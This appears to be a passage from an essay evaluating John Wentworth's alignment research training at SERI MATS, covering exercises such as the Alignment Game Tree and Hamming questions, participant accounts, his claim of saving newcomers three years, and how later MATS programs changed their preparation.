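Both branches fail because each relies on a proxy for what people want, and the proxy stops matching what they want once a capable system works hard to maximize it. Wentworth illustrates this in *Why Agent Foundations?* with a story about a Soviet factory that made useless nails, tiny ones when planners rewarded the number of nails and huge ones when they rewarded total weight.

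In the second round, in week five, participants looked for recurring failures of this kind, which Wentworth calls taut constraints. If a baker has 10 kilograms of flour and 100 eggs, and each cake takes 1 kilogram of flour and 2 eggs, the baker can make ten cakes. Flour is the taut constraint, so more eggs won't help. In *Principles for Alignment/Agency Projects*, Wentworth argues that researchers who work around a taut constraint eventually fail and leave the field no closer to solving it. A commenter asked what to do if the hard part is impossible, and suggested trying to prove that it is, since such a proof often shows how to reformulate the problem.

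RohanS found that playing quickly requires knowing many proposals and their weaknesses by heart. For people who don't, he recommends keeping descriptions of the proposals open during the exercise, so they can learn them as they play. Before the second round, participants also read about known obstacles, including parts of Eliezer Yudkowsky's "List of Lethalities". Working in small groups probably also made the tree easier to handle. In the summer, about 15 people had built one tree together, and many complained that it was unmanageable.

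As evidence that the method leads people to the right problems, Wentworth says that he, Paul Christiano and Scott Garrabrant all arrived by different paths at "ontology identification", the problem of matching the concepts inside an AI to the things people care about. He says Christiano got there within months of adopting a similar method of proposing and breaking ideas, after years on other approaches. But the three researchers know one another's work, so they may have converged because they share assumptions. A group whose proposals are too much alike can make a similar mistake by taking an obstacle those proposals share for a general one. Both proposals in the illustration train an AI to maximize a score, so the tree can't show that every approach faces the same obstacle.

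### Does looking for holes do harm?

In September 2022, Wentworth posted an essay arguing that most newcomers start with the same few flawed ideas and progress faster if they actively look for problems in their plans. He also guessed that the summer program saved a typical participant about three years. Readers raised two objections that apply to the training.

One reader worried that people reject ideas because success isn't guaranteed, when they should reject only those that are guaranteed to fail. If no idea is guaranteed to succeed, the field could keep abandoning ideas soon after starting on them. Wentworth conceded that this could happen in principle, but said a plan that fails at the first surprise will fail in practice, because surprises are certain in a new domain. He said newcomers often reply that a particular failure is unlikely and overlook the many similar failures it represents.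 He added that people often claim to know nothing about whether an idea will work when there is plenty of evidence about close analogues.

Another reader answered that it is very hard to reason correctly without proper experiments, and that nobody had given a clear mechanism by which rewarding an AI for making people smile must fail. Wentworth replied that no one will prove such things either way in a field this young, and that most people should drop whatever looks unlikely to work, while perhaps one or two keep trying. This division of effort makes sense if the field is fairly good at judging what is unlikely to work. The critics doubted that it is, and looking for flaws can't settle the question, because people rely on the same judgment to decide which flaws count.

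The second objection concerned deference. In an exercise called "train a shoulder John", participants had spent two days in the summer practicing predicting Wentworth's criticisms, and a third day predicting Yudkowsky's. One commenter feared that a newcomer who gets used to hearing a mentor dismiss ideas will never notice when the dismissal is wrong. Another suspected that imagining Yudkowsky's responses had already led too many researchers to adopt a crude version of his way of thinking.

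Wentworth said he normally gives trainees little feedback on their ideas for this reason, and prefers them to criticize one another. He had presented the exercise as building a model of him so that they would keep his views separate from their own. As evidence that this worked, he mentioned several conversations in which he disagreed with a participant, who replied that their "John model" had predicted this. The participant had evidently kept the idea despite expecting his objection. Wentworth admitted that this wasn't quite direct evidence. It also leaves out any ideas that participants dropped because they expected him to dislike them, since he would never hear about those. He thought the exercise had relatively large drawbacks and advised most groups not to copy it.

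### Evidence, tools and plans

A workshop in week five focused on Wentworth's remark about analogues. Participants chose an alignment strategy, found its closest real-world analogue and asked what the analogue's record implied for the strategy. For AI safety via debate, in which AIs argue opposing sides before a human judge, the analogue was a jury trial. Wentworth thinks the unreliability of juries is a bad sign for debate. RohanS was inclined to agree but wanted to hear the best case for debate before dismissing it.

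His caution seems right, because jury mistakes don't show whether juries would make more of them after hearing only one side, and that comparison matters for anyone deciding whether to use debate. RohanS called the exercise promising, but he had trouble finding good analogies for some proposals and learned little without them.

The next day, participants invented instruments that could do for alignment what the microscope did for biology. They could be fanciful at first, but then had to specify one instrument's inputs and outputs and how someone might build it. RohanS came up with little that interested him and would have liked more historical examples beforehand. Wentworth's *Research Hamming Questions*, which participants used the following week, gives two, the thermometer and Claude Shannon's measure of information. It also has a more manageable prompt, asking where a field is stuck because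 nobody can measure something. Doing that part first would probably have helped.

At the end of week five, participants opened a blank document and wrote down everything they knew about alignment, or about agency if they preferred, using a technique from Nate Soares. RohanS called it a great exercise and planned to repeat it for longer than the hour he had. In the summer, Wentworth had used a similar document to supply ideas for the other exercises, and had told people to include hunches and not to worry about mistakes. The winter group wrote their documents after most of the exercises that could have used those ideas.

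The mathematician Richard Hamming used to ask colleagues at Bell Labs what the important problems in their field were, and then why they weren't working on them. Wentworth's version approaches the first question from ten more angles, and participants spent five minutes on each. For one, they considered what a perfected version of the field would have achieved. For another, they looked for things the field pursues that only look like solutions. This one is named after pica, a condition in which people who lack a nutrient crave something that doesn't contain it, such as ice. RohanS found the exercise very useful overall, though some questions led to better ideas than others.

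RohanS had more trouble turning his answers into a plan. The next day, participants formed groups to work together or hold one another accountable, and he couldn't decide how to split his time between learning and research. A reader of the Hamming questions had noted that Hamming counted a problem as important only if someone had a reasonable way to attack it. A newcomer may be able to name the field's biggest problems without having a reasonable way to attack them, and the exercise gives little help with finding one.

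On the third day, participants presented their plans to Wentworth on a virtual stage. RohanS enjoyed the session but thought it was mostly useful for hearing Wentworth's miscellaneous opinions, which he could also have found in Wentworth's posts. A more concrete plan would have got him more useful criticism. He prepared for the final day's question-and-answer session by working through Wentworth's latest research plan and trying to identify every belief behind it, stated or unstated. This gave him several specific questions, and he found the answers useful.

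## Did the training work, and did it shape later MATS programs?

Wentworth guessed that the summer program had saved the median participant about three years on what he called the "Path of Alignment Maturity", a newcomer's progress from a flawed first idea to plausibly useful work. He thought this progress took most people about five years.

### Where the three years come from

Wentworth said he had "very limited data" for the five-year estimate, including his own history. He had started in about 2016 with a version of a popular idea in which an AI learns what a person wants by cooperating with them. He reckoned that five years of earlier work on related problems had saved him three or four years. If both guesses are right, 14 weeks of his program improved a newcomer's judgment nearly as much as five years of background work had improved his.

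Wentworth based his three-year estimate on a "very tentative and subjective" impression of about a dozen people, whose project ideas seemed to him about as good as those of a typical person three years further along. He had no comparison group, and it was too early to see what the participants would go on to do. He was also judging his own students, who had practiced predicting his criticisms, so they had probably learned to bring him ideas he would find hard to fault, which weren't necessarily better.

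The claim of gaining three years in 14 weeks implies covering 170 weeks' worth of ground in that time, or learning at about 12 times the normal speed. Thomas Larsen, a member of the summer cohort, gave a lower figure in a testimonial for MATS, saying the program helped him learn alignment more than three times as fast as he would have alone. He would otherwise have been studying infra-Bayesianism, a mathematical theory of reasoning under uncertainty, because he liked the mathematics.

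Fourteen weeks at exactly three times the normal rate would save 28 weeks, about half a year. The two figures don't strictly conflict, because Larsen said "more than" three, and learning about alignment isn't the same as coming up with good projects. He also spent the following winter with Nate Soares and credited MATS as a whole, so his testimonial is weak evidence about Wentworth's exercises in particular.

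The estimate doesn't apply to the online training that RohanS took. Wentworth made it before that training began, and he attributed the summer's progress to a combination of things, including the Alignment Game Tree, practice in predicting criticisms, informal arguments within teams, and his encouragement to change direction. The winter trainees had much less time together and no lasting teams to argue in, and RohanS's day-by-day account doesn't include the prediction exercise. Some trainees later did two months of research in Berkeley, but any progress they made there would be a result of the whole program, not the training alone.

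### Three projects in three weeks

Garrett, Chu and Johannes, a team from the summer cohort, gave a less flattering account. *How (not) to choose a research project* describes their first three weeks working with Wentworth, during which they dropped two projects and started a third.

They first wanted a general method for finding True Names, and planned to test it by having people use it on everyday concepts such as roundness. After reading a probability textbook by the physicist E. T. Jaynes and talking to the alignment researcher Alex Turner, they decided it was a bad project.

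Next, they tried to improve on standard information theory. Yudkowsky asked for a concrete example of how this would help solve alignment, and they didn't have one. Their third plan was to compare a language model's weights before and after reinforcement learning, which seems to make models act more like agents. They hoped the changes would show which computations were responsible for this behavior.

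Wentworth would probably count this as progress. When a reader asked how to tell whether a planned residence for alignment researchers in Berlin was helping them, he suggested watching how often people switched projects or ideas. A switch often means someone's understanding has changed. He added that the measure would stop working if people started switching to score well on it.

A more basic weakness is that a team can switch from a good project to a bad one. A commenter thought the third project was too hard, because agency probably depends on things like goals and search that nobody could yet identify inside a network. The team would be unable to tell changes in agency from changes in skill or random changes. He compared this to disturbing clumps of atoms in an early computer to work out how it divides numbers, without knowing that it contains transistors.

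The team replied that they could restore the original weights in a few parts of the network at a time and watch how the model's behavior changed, for example which chess moves it made. They accepted his suggestion to try something simpler first. Their reply was reasonable, but it doesn't show whether the third project was better than the two they had abandoned.

The Game Tree had given them little help in choosing. Most of their criticisms applied to only one proposal, and they spent much of the time arguing about whether a problem really affected the proposal. They instead drew a tree of problems, with "Alignment" at the top, then what makes it hard, then what they would have to solve to overcome each difficulty. Each member first drew a tree alone. Then they merged the trees and looked for problems that kept coming up.

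One recurring obstacle was the lack of True Names for concepts such as agency and value, which led them to the first project they dropped. They had found the kind of obstacle Wentworth wants people to look for, but still had no good way to attack it. Afterwards they recommended listing several very important problems and picking one for which you have a clever idea. They also thought they should have drawn a second tree after reading existing research, since the obstacles other researchers had run into would have improved it.

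Wentworth had told them that the True Names project was "the best he's heard yet", which excited them. They later decided the project was silly and warned readers not to treat such praise as evidence that a project is any good. They joked that he might have been too hungry to think, but actually explained in a footnote, written in a simple code, that he had looked at only a few of the cohort's projects by then and the others were even worse. His praise was therefore accurate, but a beginner can easily take "best" to mean "good".

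The episode is mildly reassuring about deference, because the team abandoned a project their mentor had praised. They still drew on his way of thinking. Their list of advice for choosing projects includes his "firehose" of information and his warning against dodging the hard problem. Chu also found that she often had better ideas when she put on a hat like Wentworth's and pretended to be him. After the team ran out of advice to add, she put on the hat and came up with five more items within minutes.

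### Too little time in winter

The best evidence about the winter workshops concerns their pace. Wentworth admitted that he had allowed too little time for many of them. In another comment on *Content and Takeaways from SERI MATS Training Program with John Wentworth*, a second participant wrote that they and RohanS seemed to have struggled to finish the same exercises, and hoped that future versions would account for this. Two participants and the teacher all reported the problem, so it is probably real, though the second participant didn't say which exercises they meant.

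Doubling the length of every workshop would have doubled the total hours or left room for only 12 of the 24. Wentworth said that different exercises help different people, depending on their background and how much they have already thought about alignment. He added that people can't tell from the list which ones will help them, so they more or less have to try them all. If that is right, a teacher can't easily shorten the program without cutting something valuable to somebody. Someone working alone, however, can try everything briefly and then spend longer on whatever seems useful.

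### How MATS changed its preparation

MATS kept the 2022 format, with online training before the research phase, for the next cohort. In summer 2023, the training phase lasted most of June and combined a common course, Alignment 201, with whatever each mentor assigned. Rocket, Gil and colleagues report in *MATS Summer 2023 Retrospective* that 69 scholars began this phase. About 25% attended none of the four discussion groups for the course, and only about 15% attended all four.

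The organizers thought the low attendance was probably because many mentors had set their own reading, and some had told their scholars to give the course lower priority. Scholars rated the course 6.8 out of 10 on average. Its "net promoter score" was −18, meaning that the percentage who gave it a 9 or 10 was 18 points lower than the percentage who gave it a 6 or less. The research phase scored +69 on the same measure. The low attendance suggests that scholars put their own mentor's preparation first when it competes with the course, which is a point in favor of mentors designing their own training, as Wentworth did.

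MATS dropped the course for the next cohort because of feedback from scholars and a lack of time, according to *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective* by Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues. In its place, scholars had seven weekly discussions of AI safety strategy, on questions such as how hard alignment is and what AI companies are doing. These took place during the research phase, so most scholars no longer had a separate period of training. The median scholar attended four of the seven. More than half of the scholars would have preferred fewer discussions, and MATS planned to make them opt-in.

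Neel Nanda, who studies how neural networks work internally, kept a training phase for his own stream. He accepted 30 people into about a month of online training. They watched him do research live, attended his lectures, read papers together and programmed in pairs. They spent the last two weeks on a research sprint, also in pairs, and he chose the ten people who would continue mainly based on their results. The organizers believed the training was probably worthwhile for the others too, and noted that many people chose to follow it with no chance of advancing.

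Like Wentworth, Nanda teaches his own approach to research online before the in-person phase. But Nanda's trainees spent the two-week sprint on one piece of work, while Wentworth's usually moved on to a new exercise the next day. The sprint also gave Nanda work to judge, and pairs who got through could continue the same project in Berkeley.

By 2025, fellows (as MATS now calls its participants) learned mainly by doing a project. MATS's *Summer 2025* page describes a ten-week research phase with 98 fellows and 57 mentors. Fellows meet their mentor for at least an hour a week, and most also meet weekly with a research manager, who helps with strategy and obstacles. Workshops on parts of the research process and seminars on AI safety run alongside the research. One participant in both the summer 2023 and summer 2025 programs recalled having to take an online safety course before the first but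 not before the second.

The 2026 programs follow the same pattern. According to *Applying to MATS*, a guide to the summer program, most fellows define their project with their mentor in the early weeks. In the largest group of streams, dozens of researchers from Anthropic, OpenAI and other organizations pitch projects at the start, and fellows get about a week to try some before stating their preferences. Nanda still runs his research sprint. MATS also began running three programs a year, and *MATS Autumn 2026 Fellowship* announced the first autumn cohort, which lasted ten weeks and ended on 4 December.

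Wentworth's final weeks were supposed to teach newcomers to find the important problems themselves. A fellow who chooses from a list of pitches has less need for that skill, because they can rely on a senior researcher's judgment about what is worth doing. In an online discussion of MATS's recruitment, one commenter argued that most senior researchers already have more good ideas than they can carry out, so the field mainly needs people with strong technical skills. Another doubted that those ideas were likely to solve alignment and thought good ideas were still scarce, which would strengthen the case for Wentworth's training.

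Wentworth returned as a mentor in summer 2023, but he isn't among the 23 mentors listed for winter 2023–24. It is unclear whether he has mentored for MATS since. MATS still supports some work like his. Its summer 2026 streams include one on agent foundations, the mathematical study of what agents are, for people with both philosophical and mathematical skill.

### Did his exercises spread?

Wentworth wanted the training to shape later MATS programs. In September 2022, he wrote that most of his summer material, apart from the prediction exercises, should work for many more people. One reader, impressed by the three-year estimate, asked whether he should work on the training instead of his research. Wentworth answered that his research was still more valuable, partly because the field would need a shared theoretical framework before it could absorb many more researchers. But he said plans were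 under way to expand the training for the next round of MATS, and that he hoped to hand most of the work to other people.

RohanS attended the next round, when Wentworth was still running the workshops himself. The MATS retrospectives don't mention whether he later handed them over. The nine workshops in summer 2023 covered subjects such as theories of change, grant applications and career planning. One workshop the following winter was on making research ideas more concrete, which is close to something Wentworth cared about, but another mentor, Erik Jenner, helped run it.

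The closest resemblance is in the "T-model of research", which MATS used in 2023 to explain what it was teaching. Ryan Kidd, who was directing the program, had written *How MATS addresses “mass movement building” concerns* (2023) in response to critics who thought such programs were expanding the field too quickly. One worry was that they brought in too many naive or overly deferential people. A reply in the comments on that post sets out the model, which has three parts:

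- Breadth includes reviewing the literature, collecting useful tools from different fields and noticing gaps.
- Depth includes forming hypotheses that can be tested and carrying out a project.
- Epistemology includes identifying how AI could cause harm, generating many ideas and discarding most of them, "builder/breaker methodology", and breaking problems down as if computing power or time were infinite.

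Builder/breaker works much like the Game Tree, and the infinite-compute method closely resembles Wentworth's hypercomputer exercise. MATS could have taken both from him, since he had taught his versions to two of its cohorts, though he may still have been teaching the winter one.

But another obvious possible source for builder/breaker is the Eliciting Latent Knowledge report by Paul Christiano's Alignment Research Center. Wentworth himself mentions that report's version of the method alongside his Game Tree as a way to speed newcomers up. Imagining unlimited computing power was also common in theoretical work on AI before 2022. And the T-model includes nothing specific to Wentworth, such as True Names, type signatures or prototypical examples. If MATS had based this part of its teaching on his curriculum, at least one of those would probably appear.

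Scholar Support, the coaching service that MATS introduced in winter 2022–23, may also reflect Wentworth's influence. Its staff helped scholars plan projects and get past obstacles, and a few scholars said they used the sessions for "rubberducking", which sounds like what Wentworth's facilitator did. But programmers were rubberducking long before he taught it, and MATS gave different reasons for the service. Mentors had little time for each scholar, and scholars could be reluctant to admit problems to a mentor who would decide whether they advanced. The coaches therefore kept what scholars told them separate from evaluation.

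The timing also suggests that the winter workshops didn't inspire the staff coaching. Before the workshops began, SERI MATS had already told applicants that staff would act as teaching assistants and might help with research mentorship. The summer program could have prompted this, but the organizers don't say so. After a trial with the scholars mentored by Ethan Perez, they replaced most of the optional coaching with research management, in which staff also kept mentors informed about their scholars' progress. Their reasons for this change were unrelated to Wentworth.

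MATS doesn't credit Wentworth's stream for any of these changes. Its summary of the winter 2022–23 cohort mentions Scholar Support, workshops on research tools and technical writing, and study groups that scholars organized on linear algebra and the inner workings of neural networks. It doesn't mention his six weeks of exercises. The summer 2023 retrospective names him only as a returning mentor. His influence on the program's design is plausible but undocumented. MATS moved further from his model when it dropped the general training that came before the research phase.

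Wentworth may have had more influence through the people he taught. Larsen, for example, became a grantmaker at the Long-Term Future Fund, which supports many alignment researchers. He returned to run workshops on grant applications for the summer 2023 and winter 2023–24 scholars. The workshops covered how the fund makes decisions, but judging other people's research plans also gave him plenty of opportunities to pass on what he had learned about choosing a problem.
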